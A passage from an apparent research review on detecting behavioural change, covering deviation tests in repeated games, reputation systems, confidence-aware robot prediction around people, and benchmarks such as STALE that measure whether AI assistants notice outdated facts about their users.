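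If the players are also patient enough, the strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε + γ by deviating. It can support any achievable payoffs that give every player at least as much as they would get under punishment.

The longer cheating takes to detect, the more patient players must be for it not to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains 1 point a round until detected and then loses 2 points a round forever. If detection is immediate, cheating doesn't pay as long as the cheat values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If detection takes ten rounds, the cheat must value each round at least about 90% as much as the one before, and if it takes a hundred, about 99%.

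This continuous test covers only constant deviations, so the equilibrium result does too. A player who behaves well first and cheats later is harder to catch, because the test compares the agreement with the player's whole record. Suppose a player agreed to cooperate 80% of the time but cooperates only 20% of the time. With a threshold of 200, the test typically catches the player in about eight rounds if the cheating starts in the first round. If the player keeps the agreement for a hundred rounds before cheating, the test takes about 32 rounds to catch the change, and after a thousand rounds it takes about 95.

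The batch version avoids this by judging each block of rounds separately. Players then have no good reason to deviate after almost any history that honest play could produce. But with two players, two actions each and an ε of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds. If the agreed strategies are random, a wrongful punishment is also certain eventually, though it usually comes so late that it hardly affects the players' discounted payoffs.

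### Detecting that a group has left equilibrium

Both versions of Test-then-Punish require the players to know what they agreed to, but the main method of Gauthier and colleagues needs only the payoffs. For every player and every alternative action, it compares what the player earned with what the alternative would have earned against the same moves by the others. In equilibrium, no alternative does better on average. The method places a bet on each alternative doing better and raises an alarm when any bet grows large enough.

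The researchers first checked for false alarms in a game with two players and two actions each. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 20%, but in 300 simulations of 4,000 equilibrium rounds, the method raised a false alarm in only three. With bets eight times as large, the rate rose to 15%. They also tried a less strict version, which limits the expected share of accusations that are false instead of the chance of any false accusation. When both players deviated slightly from equilibrium, this version raised the alarm about 1.15 times as fast as the stricter one.

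The difference was larger in a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each of twenty players faced all the others. Fifteen chose evenly among the three moves, and five played Rock 60% of the time. The strict version took 2,025 rounds on average to raise an alarm, and the less strict one took 1,248. When the researchers used the first fifty rounds to pick the ten most suspicious of the sixty combinations of player and action, and tested only those, the strict version's average fell to 1,438 rounds and the less strict one's to 802.

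The test mostly flagged the fifteen players who were still choosing evenly. The group was playing too much Rock, so these players could have profited by switching to Paper but did not. The test correctly detected that the group was no longer in equilibrium, but an agent that punished the flagged players would have punished the wrong ones.

The method is also unsuitable for protecting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. While two players cooperate, each could earn 1 point more in any round by defecting, so the test would eventually raise an alarm. It would raise no alarm during constant mutual defection. To protect cooperation, the agent has to use the researchers' other method, which compares play with a specified policy, as in their soccer and predator experiments.

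### Teaching an agent in order to exploit it

Some partners deliberately encourage a false model so they can exploit it later. Researchers call this the "get taught and exploited" problem, a name that later work credits to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007).

Teaching can be friendly, as when Tit-for-Tat teaches its partner to cooperate by answering cooperation with cooperation. *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019) presents a simple game for studying how an agent can steer an opponent towards an action the agent prefers, and uses a computer search to find the best strategies against an opponent that learns. While the teaching lasts, a learner may be unable to tell a partner who wants lasting cooperation from one who plans to exploit it.

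An agent with a fixed alarm threshold can at least make open betrayal unprofitable. The forgiving agent from the first example has its alarm at six steps and punishes for ten rounds. A partner who constantly defects against it gains about 9 points before the alarm and loses about 20 during the punishment. In this game, a punishment that lasts more than half as long as detection deters a partner who cares about its own payoff.

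A partner does gain overall if it defects in only 30% of rounds. Because the agent misreads some moves, it sees defections in about 38% of rounds, and its detection score tends to fall back to zero. The alarm comes after 167 rounds on average, by which time the partner has gained 50 points and the agent has lost 150. The punishment then takes back only 20 of the partner's points. With the alarm set at nine steps, the partner could continue for about 830 rounds, and the agent could lose about 750 points.

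The agent still earns 2.1 points a round in the meantime, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so it has a reason to put up with the partner even if it suspects the partner. To make this betrayal unprofitable, the agent would have to punish for more than 25 rounds, which would make false alarms worse for honest partners. Whatever the threshold, a test that allows for honest mistakes also lets through deliberate defections that look the same, so a partner who knows the threshold can defect as often as the test allows.

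### Spending a good reputation

In markets and networks where agents share their experiences, a dishonest agent can build up a good reputation and then exploit the trust it brings. In the Beta Reputation System, a standard method, an agent's trust score is

(good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2).

A seller with a hundred good deals and no bad ones has a score of 0.99. If the seller then starts cheating every customer, it takes a hundred bad deals for the score to fall to 0.5. If every deal loses 10% of its weight each time a new one arrives, seven bad deals are enough, but a few unlucky deals then lower an honest seller's score much more.

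Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, propose RaPTaR, a method for selecting which past experiences are still relevant. It uses the outcomes of interactions instead of trust scores, because a score can be inaccurate even when the other agent hasn't changed. After each interaction, it splits the recent outcomes into an older and a newer part at every possible point, starting from the most recent. If a statistical test finds that the two parts differ, RaPTaR discards the older outcomes but stores their average and how long that behaviour lasted. It uses these records to predict what the agent might do next.

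In simulations with twenty agents that could all deal with each other, agents using the Beta Reputation System earned between 0.590 and 0.599 per time step with RaPTaR, and between 0.552 and 0.578 with fixed windows or gradual forgetting. The advantage was smaller in networks where most agents had only one or two possible partners, because they had little choice about whom to deal with. With another trust model, TRAVOS, gradual forgetting did as well as RaPTaR when the researchers chose the right rate.

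RaPTaR performed about equally well whether its test used a significance level of 5% or 80%. At 80%, the test should report changes almost constantly, even when nothing has changed. These false alarms probably did little harm because they only make the agent discard some data. In the prisoner's dilemma, a false alarm can end beneficial cooperation.

Player and Griffiths did not test deliberate betrayal. Their simulated agents changed according to randomly generated patterns, whether or not anyone trusted them. RaPTaR also assumes that agents report their experiences honestly and that all members of a group behave alike, so a single cheat in an honest group could be hard to spot. An agent that had learned how RaPTaR makes predictions could repeat a pattern until others relied on it, and then break it.

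### Protection that does not depend on motives

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, try to remove the incentive to exploit the agent. Their algorithm, LAFF, searches among several strategies, each suited to a different class of opponent. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it punishes the opponent by switching to a policy that enforces a fair payoff. Opponents then have no incentive to use an algorithm that limits the agent to that payoff or less.

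This kind of deterrence, like the punishment in Test-then-Punish, works only if the opponent cares about its own future payoff. It doesn't stop an opponent that is spiteful, badly designed or about to leave the game.

Worst-case guarantees, such as the loss certificates used in poker, apply to these opponents too. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) starts from a strategy that is only close to equilibrium and requires the adapting agent never to do worse than that strategy's worst case. Adaptation Safety, the standard proposed by Ge and colleagues, similarly requires that adapting not make a strategy more exploitable. An agent that meets this standard may still lose to a deceiver, but learning from the deceiver does not increase the most it can lose.

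In the prisoner's dilemma, Tit-for-Tat has a strong guarantee of this kind if the agent reads every move correctly. Over a whole game, the agent's total can't fall more than 1 point below the 1 point a round that constant defection guarantees, whatever the partner's motives. After a betrayal, the agent defects until its partner cooperates, and it earns 4 points in that round. The partner therefore has to give the agent those 4 points before it can betray the agent again.

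If the agent misreads one move in five, this guarantee no longer holds. Against a constant defector, the agent mistakenly cooperates in about 20% of rounds and falls 0.2 points a round below the guarantee. It can still limit its total loss by capping the number of times it cooperates, since it loses at most 1 point relative to the guarantee each time. But once it reaches the cap, it has to defect against honest partners as well.

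## Robots working near people and machines whose behaviour shifts

A robot can stay safe around people by standing still or keeping far away, but then it gets little done. To work close by, it has to predict where people will move and plan around them. If the prediction is stale, the robot may hit someone. Most of the methods for games first detect a change and then switch to cautious play. A robot can instead make its predictions less certain as soon as they start to fail, and keep clear of the larger area where the person might now be.

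### Confidence in a model of people

This approach needs a model that gives every possible action a probability. Roboticists often use the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which assumes that a person has a goal and usually chooses actions that serve it. If Q(u) measures how well an action u serves the goal, its probability is

P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions).

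The probability of an action therefore grows exponentially with how well it serves the goal. The coefficient β sets the strength of this effect. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the best one.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β, traditionally a measure of how rational a person is, as the robot's confidence in its model of that person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their steps look random under a model that includes their destination and omits the spill. The robot estimates β from the observed steps using Bayes' rule.

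Suppose a person has two possible actions whose values differ by 1, and β is either 3 or 0. At β = 3 the person takes the better action with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, and at β = 0 with probability 50%. The robot starts out 90% sure that β is 3. If the person then takes the worse action, which has a probability of 4.7% at β = 3, the robot's belief falls to

0.9 × 0.047 / (0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

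A second unexpected action lowers it to about 0.07. The robot's prediction averages over both values of β, so the probability it gives to the worse action rises from 9% to 29% after the first unexpected action and to 47% after the second, when it is preparing for both actions almost equally.

The robot's confidence returns more slowly than it falls, because an unexpected action is about 10.5 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 3, while an expected action is only 1.9 times as likely at β = 3 as at β = 0. After two surprises, the robot needs to see eight expected actions in a row before its belief that β = 3 is above 0.9 again.

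A long run of expected actions could also make the robot too sure of its model. After twenty expected actions, it would take seven surprising ones to bring the belief in β = 3 below one half. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly towards an even spread at every step. If the robot spreads 5% of its belief evenly over the two values of β each time, two surprising actions bring the belief in β = 3 down to a quarter or less, however long the run lasted.

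The robot learns nothing about β from a choice between two actions that serve the goal equally well, because both are equally likely at any β. The running-error method of Mridul and colleagues has the same limitation when its model predicts that both actions are equally likely.

The robot applies the action probabilities step by step to predict how likely the person is to be at each place at each future moment. With a high β, the likely places form a narrow band leading to the goal, while with a low β they spread out in all directions. The planner rejects any point on its path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, allowing for the largest error the robot could make in following the path. When the prediction spreads, the path usually bends further from the person.

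### Tests with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter drone. They compared inferring the drone's confidence β, using about ten candidate values, with fixing it low (β = 0.05) or high (β = 10).

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three settings were about equally safe and fast. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone almost always kept a safe distance with the inferred β but came closer to the person with both fixed settings. It also reached its destination sooner with the inferred β. In a third test, people visited two known goals and then headed for an unknown one. The drone kept about the same minimum distance with all three settings, but it arrived several seconds sooner with the inferred β.

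Oddly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people in the coffee-spill test, possibly because a very wide prediction makes each individual place look safe. The drone flew in a room 3.66 metres square, and entering a 30-centimetre square around the person counted as a collision. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of a collision at any given point would be about 0.7%, before any allowance for tracking error. This is below the 1% limit, so the planner could accept a path through the middle of the room. It would still avoid the person at short range, where the prediction has had little time to spread.

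The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people ignore the robot. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### Drivers who respond to the robot

People may plausibly ignore a small drone, but drivers respond when another car merges in front of them. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, included this response in a safety monitor, a program that takes over from a car's planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. A standard monitor protects the car against anything the other driver could physically do, much like a maximin strategy, and it often interrupts the planner.

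Tian and colleagues' monitor models the other driver as a player in a Stackelberg game, either a leader who expects the robot car to adapt or a follower who makes room. It infers the driver's role and β together from recent driving, and stops guarding against manoeuvres that are very unlikely under this model. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls, the range of likely manoeuvres widens, and the monitor goes back to guarding against the worst case.

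The table shows the number of time steps in which each monitor took control, averaged over twenty simulated interactions per case. The third kind of driver held the controls constant, as a distracted person might.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
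| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. The adaptive monitor interrupted much less than the worst-case one when the driver fitted the model, and about as often when the driver did not. Tian and colleagues then removed each part of the model in turn. Without β, the monitor kept relying on the game model when the driver was distracted, and the cars collided in 25% of interactions. With β but no game model, there were no collisions, but the monitor took control for 24.7 steps even with a driver who was making room, because it classified ordinary cooperation as unpredictable driving.

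The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer of these encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor. It also flagged some that the human drivers had handled without its help, so it was still more cautious than people are. As with the recorded walks, neither car could respond to what the monitor would have done.

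Many newer driving systems predict other cars with neural networks, which have no built-in β. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, added one to Trajectron++, a network that predicts a bell-shaped distribution over a driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance of this distribution by β, which ranges from 1 for full confidence down to a low value that the designer chooses. At their lowest value, 0.03, the distribution is almost six times as wide as at full confidence. The car then needs to calculate everywhere the other driver could be within three seconds. Doing this afresh for each new β would take too long, so they trained a second network in advance to cover a range of predictions. A collision check takes about four milliseconds.

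They tried it on two scenes from a recorded traffic dataset, with the robot car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second (about 76 km/h). In one scene, another driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With β, the robot car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes gently. Without β, it detects the danger two seconds later, at 10 metres, and crashes because even the hardest braking in the simulation takes 22 metres to stop the car. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars nearby stay still, which misleads the network. The robot car detects the danger at 48 metres with β and at 6 metres without it, again too late to avoid a crash.

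This is a demonstration with two scenes, which Nakamura and Bansal picked because such manoeuvres are rare in the data and the network was likely to predict them badly. They also adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both. They found that raising this minimum delays the return of confidence after the U-turn, probably because it makes the wide and narrow predictions more alike, so each accurate forecast gives less evidence for the narrow one.

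### A partner arm that switches behaviour

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates two robot arms sharing a workspace of 60 by 40 centimetres. One arm picks up and places objects. Its partner behaves in one of four ways: a Helper brings the object closer, a Competitor tries to grab it first, a Blocker gets in the way, and a Passive partner barely moves. Once in each 200-step episode, between steps 30 and 100, the partner switches to another type without warning. The researchers ran 1,200 episodes covering all twelve possible switches and counted a collision whenever the arms' hands came within 10 centimetres.

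After the change, the arms had an average of 2.34 collisions per episode without a detector and 1.11 with one (the mean across the different detectors). All the detectors caught every change within five steps, but they differed widely in how many they caught within three.

| Detector | Changes detected within three steps | Collisions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 85.7% | 1.01 |
| Mamba | 85.0% | 1.11 |
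| Transformer | 82.5% | 1.29 |
| LIAM | 62.4% | 0.99 |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | 58.1% | 1.06 |
| GRU | 33.2% | 1.15 |
| BToM | 30.4% | 1.20 |

Mamba, the transformer and GRU are general-purpose networks for sequences, while LIAM and BToM infer what the partner intends. UA-ToM, the researchers' own detector, is an add-on with about a million parameters that leaves the robot's controller unchanged. It keeps a running summary of the partner's behaviour, rechecks it against the last few steps, and compares it with a typical example of each partner type. It also predicts the partner's next action and measures the error, which more than doubles just after the partner's behaviour changes. This takes 7.4 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step.

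The difference between three steps and five is only a tenth of a second, but it can matter when the arms are close. If their hands are 15 centimetres apart and approaching each other at 25 centimetres per second, they will reach the 10-centimetre collision limit in four steps. A detector that responds within three steps leaves a moment to turn away, but one that takes five responds too late. A test that accepts any alarm within five steps would score both detectors the same.

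Faster detection did not lead to fewer collisions in this experiment. GRU caught only a third of the changes within three steps, yet its collision rate was close to UA-ToM's, and the differences between detectors were small compared with the variation between runs. Naik and colleagues also report average delays of 10 to 12 steps for the same detectors, which is impossible if every detection came within five steps, so the two figures must have been counted differently. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. On the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed changes, UA-ToM scored 0.56 out of 1 in a single run.

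In longer episodes of 300 steps, nearly all the detectors caught more than 95% of changes. The researchers then compared how long the hands stayed within 15 centimetres of each other after the change.

| Method | Changes detected | Collisions after the change | Steps at close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 97.5% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Told of the change at once | 100% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Mamba | 98.5% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
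| LIAM | 97.3% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| No detection | 0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |

UA-ToM kept the arm out of close range slightly better than perfect detection did, but the advantage was only half a step, or 25 milliseconds, which is well within the variation between runs. Naik and colleagues explain, plausibly, that an arm that learns of the change at once also changes its strategy at once, and the sudden turn can carry it briefly into the danger zone. UA-ToM revises its estimate over about ten steps, so the arm changes course smoothly.

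An arm with no detector did just as well in these longer episodes, so the halving of collisions in the shorter ones did not carry over. LIAM detected almost as many changes as UA-ToM but left the arms at close range for nearly three times as long, which suggests that what the arm does after detecting a change can matter more than whether it detects one.

Naik and colleagues also tested the detectors in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the partner could turn lazy, erratic or destructive. In the hardest kitchen, UA-ToM's detection rate in a bad run was about 87%, compared with 57% for GRU. With the robot arms, UA-ToM's most useful signal had been the prediction error. In the game it relied more on recent steps, probably because a single move reveals less than an arm's motion does.

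All the partners in the study followed scripts. A person might change gradually, behave in a way that fits none of the four types, or react to the robot's retreat. The detectors had also trained on the same twelve changes they later had to recognise, and they received exact positions instead of camera images.

### Robots that freeze

Too much caution can bring a robot to a standstill. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd stops or barely moves because nearly everything it could do looks risky. Predicting a wider range of movements for each person makes this more likely. In three seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can reach any point within 4.2 metres, a circle of about 55 square metres.

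Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran into this problem when they tested their robot around real people, with up to five walking between changing destinations in a room of 52 square metres. The robot estimates β and the person's goal together by simulating 8,192 possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor, fast enough to update the prediction for one person 125 times a second. With several people present, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees up space but makes the robot less prepared for someone who suddenly starts walking.

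The robot still had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's real behaviour. They also noticed that people often adjusted their paths to the robot, which the model did not account for. A robot whose model leaves this out may wait for a gap that people would have made for it, as happened with Tian and colleagues' monitor when it ran without its game model.

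Other methods widen predictions without assuming that people have goals. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, draw a circle around each predicted position and adjust its radius after every observation. If the designer accepts a 10% error rate, for example, the radius might grow by 9 centimetres each time the person is outside the circle and shrink by 1 centimetre each time they are inside it. The radius then settles at a size where the circle misses the person about one time in ten, and it grows again when people start to move differently.

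In simulated crowds, Yao and colleagues' robot collided with someone in 2.9% of runs, versus 7.3% for a similar robot without the circles, but it took 36% longer to reach its goal. Giving the robot the size of the circles lowered the collision rate only to 5.9%, and the rest of the reduction came from training that also limited how far it could enter them. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circles with ellipses, because prediction errors are often larger in one direction than in another, and a circle wide enough for the largest error blocks space needlessly in other directions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) raises a more basic problem. People respond to the robot's plan, so a new plan changes how they move and can invalidate the error rate that a fixed circle was meant to guarantee.

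Stopping doesn't always make a robot reassuring to people nearby. In pedestrian trials for *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's stop as a sign of hesitation and reported more discomfort.

### Trials with people

Recent trials suggest that robots can move safely among people, but few test how well a robot copes when someone changes their behaviour. In the ten trials reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path. The robot left its planned course only while someone was about to cross it, and it never hit anyone. But the trials included no other robot for comparison, and ten trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of one in four trials.

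*HiCrowd* (2026) reports twenty runs through a crowded science museum on a holiday, often with about ten people around the robot. The robot did not collide with anyone or freeze. A supervisor had to hold its handle throughout, so visitors may have been making way for the person as much as for the robot.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, study people who change their goals. Their robot helps a person cook one of thirty recipes and must notice when the person switches to another. It checks whether the person's actions so far, or some subset of them, could still belong to a single recipe. If not, it infers a change and keeps only the earlier steps that might also help with the new dish. In simulations covering all 870 possible changes of recipe, this method settled on the new goal sooner than a standard Bayesian one. The test on a physical robot involved only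 one person, a member of the research team. The robot recognised a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the person put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.

In Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, ten participants assembled parts with a real robot arm. The arm normally worked alongside them and avoided their hands, but when a part failed to fit, they could reach for the arm and guide it. So when a hand approached, the arm had to tell whether the participant meant to guide it or was just reaching past. The model assumes a 1% chance that the person's intention changes in each thirtieth of a second, or about one change every three seconds on average.

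One version of the arm kept checking its interpretation after it began moving towards the person, and backed off if the hand was heading elsewhere. In trials where the arm misread someone at least once, participants spent about 9 joules of effort with this version and 20 with a version that didn't check, though the results varied widely. They also rated its understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the other version.

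Neither version made people feel as safe as simpler robots did. Participants rated the self-checking arm 3.7 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.3 for an arm that moved only when they pushed it. One participant said the version without the check felt unsafe when it came closer uninvited. Most of the differences in safety ratings were too small to be statistically reliable with ten people.

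## AI assistants that act on outdated models of their users

An AI assistant learns about its user mostly from what the user happens to type. Months may pass between one remark on a subject and the next, whereas a robot arm can measure the position of a person's hand thirty times a second. Between remarks, the user can move house, fall ill or lose interest in a hobby, making the assistant's model of them outdated.

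### How a user model forms and goes stale

The simplest user model is the whole conversation history, which the assistant rereads before every answer. Long histories make this slow and expensive, so many assistants keep a separate memory. This may be a short written profile that a language model revises after new conversations. It may also be a store of brief facts, and the assistant retrieves the few that best match each request.

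An assistant can also learn from behaviour. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) created benchmark users by inferring preferences from likes, saves, comments and skipped posts on social media. For each informative action, a language model proposed up to three possible preferences, and the method kept those that enough other actions supported. An explicit action, such as a like, counted as one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence (20 likes) or 50 from implicit evidence (100 lingering views). High thresholds filter out accidental actions but delay the discovery of a new interest, just as a high alarm threshold delays a change detector. Most of the evidence was also weak, since only about 5% of the actions were explicit and nearly 64% were skips, which can mean dislike,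 distraction or hurry.

In conversation, people rarely mention that an old fact about them no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes each message as a partial view of the user's situation, shaped by what they need at that moment. For example, someone who has broken a leg asks how to recover, but has no reason to add that they have stopped cycling to work.

Retrieval can make this worse, because memory systems usually retrieve stored text that resembles the request. If the user asks how to get to the office, an earlier remark about cycling to work matches more closely than a recent one about a broken leg. The system may then leave out the recent remark altogether, whereas fictitious play would at least count it.

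A memory system may keep using a fact even after marking it as outdated. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti, a deployed memory system, marks facts as invalid when newer ones replace them, but its default method of reading the memory ignores the mark.

### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it openly. They excluded phrases such as "I no longer" and "actually, I now". Each scenario has 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel. One conversation contains the old fact, a later one the new fact, and the rest are about other things.

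In half the scenarios the conflict is direct, meaning that both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half the conflict is propagated, meaning that a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who has said they cycle to work every day later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't mention commuting, so the assistant has to infer the connection.

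The benchmark asks three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist they would be:

- **Noticing the change:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **Resisting an outdated premise:** since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a bike maintenance plan?
- **Acting on the new state:** can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The assistant answers each question separately, so one question can't give away the answer to another. A language model then grades the answers. Chao and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 240 answers and found 95.8% agreement. The model passed 2 of the 133 answers that human graders had failed, but on the third question, which tests whether the assistant acts on the new state, it failed 7 of the 42 that they had passed. Scores on that question may therefore be slightly too low.

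The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Claude Opus 4.6 column comes from the benchmark's online repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, by icedreamc.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | LightMem | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: notices | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Direct: resists | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
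| Direct: acts | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Propagated: notices | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Propagated: resists | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Propagated: acts | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, identified 92% of direct changes when asked about them. When the question assumed the old state still held, the model's answer challenged that assumption in only 30% of cases. The model did worse on propagated conflicts on all three questions.

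LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, did better than that model alone. Four other memory systems built on the same model scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the model without a memory. This comparison favours the plain model, because the researchers shortened the history to fit the model's limit but always kept the two conversations that mattered. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, which evaluates old memories as new ones arrive, reached 68.0%.

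The low scores for resisting a premise should be interpreted with care. A person with a broken leg is unlikely to request a cycling plan as though nothing had happened, and the benchmark phrases these questions as coming from someone else who is asking about the user. A new request with an outdated premise may also be a sign that the leg has healed. But most answers didn't mention the change at all, even though acknowledging it was enough to pass. An assistant could have passed by drawing up the plan and asking about the leg.

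The propagated scenarios may also be harder than everyday situations. The prompt for generating them told a language model to plant clues like a mystery novelist. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user has moved, but a careful one might infer a holiday instead. Human reviewers removed scenarios that relied on loose associations, but people could still disagree about how much an assistant should infer from examples like this one.

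### Evidence that the assistant has but does not use

An assistant can fail because it never retrieved the new fact, or because it retrieved it but still answered from the old one. Chao and colleagues told these failures apart by checking which memories LightMem retrieved before each answer.

| Question | New fact among the 20 memories retrieved | Wrong answers when it was |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the change | 77.5% | 56.1% |
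| Resists the premise | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Acts on the new state | 67.8% | 78.6% |

In about 271 of the 400 requests that required acting on the new state, the retrieved memories included the new fact. The assistant still got about 213 of those wrong, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed these answers.

The problem began when LightMem stored the new fact. In about 242 of the 400 scenarios, the old fact was among the three closest matches it found, yet it identified the old fact as needing an update in only about eight. Both facts then stayed in memory with equal standing, and the wording of each request helped determine which one the assistant used. For example, one user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the assistant correctly said that they had moved. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about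 Seattle, because the old fact ranked first and the best memory about Austin ranked tenth.

GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, so some of these failures may be due more to the model than to the memory. But most of the plain models in the test did badly even though they had both facts in their prompts and needed no separate retrieval step. They did still have to find two remarks in a novel-length text. In two Qwen models, the researchers found little sign that the model connected the new conversation with the old one as it read. Correct answers tended to go with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old, but the sample was small and the correlation doesn't show what caused the errors.

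The same gap appears in other tests. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that used software tools had the latest correct value among their retrieved memories in 55 of the harder episodes but acted on it in only 30. In *Leto* (2026), agents followed a preference that the user had stated earlier, and that was present in their context, between 32% and 64% of the time, depending on the memory system. An agent given the full history did so only 3.3% of the time. These preferences had not changed, so part of the problem is that assistants generally make poor use of what they know about users.

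### How often preferences change

The changes in STALE are abrupt and invented. Jiang and colleagues studied change in real social-media data, which covered 200 users and more than a million actions over 30 days. They followed 1,554 sustained interests, each a category of content that a user kept returning to.

| Course of the interest | Share |
|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps coming back to it | 77% |
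| Diminishing: it fades | 13% |
| Emerging: it grows | 8% |
| Bursty: it spikes briefly | 1% |

An assistant that assumed nothing had changed would be right about most of these interests, which may be why stale models are easy to overlook. Most of the changes were gradual growth or decline, which is harder to detect than an abrupt switch. A month is too short to show slower changes. Each user in the underlying dataset is also a composite of about ten people with similar interests, whose records were pooled to protect privacy. A fading interest may therefore partly reflect how different people's actions were arranged in the combined record, rather than one person's change of mind.

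The benchmark then tests whether assistants stop using a preference that has expired. Most of these preferences are short-term, such as planning a cruise, shipping a car or practising Spanish. GPT-5.5 did best when it worked from a written profile that it had revised itself, but it still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves stored facts, it did so in 51.4%. Agents that searched the user's records with software tools did so in 37% to 40%.

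The written profile also needed far fewer tokens, about 5,000 per request compared with over 400,000 for rereading the full history. A likely reason for Mem0's result is that it stores each fact separately, so a search for travel can bring up the cruise without the later evidence that the user has lost interest.

In another test, as in the move from Seattle to Portland, the user has changed cities without saying so and asks for something local. Scores ranged from 46.7% to 70.0%, though the test probably had only about thirty questions. Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools scored highest on the whole benchmark, at 53.7%. The benchmark also covers tasks such as ranking posts and replying to messages.

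### Where newer systems stand

Results on STALE have improved since May 2026, though mostly for systems that add something to the model. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) reports a score of 73.6% on the full benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 5 and a step that audits each draft answer. An earlier version of the system scored 68.6%. Without a score for the model alone, it is unclear how much the newer model and the audit each contributed.

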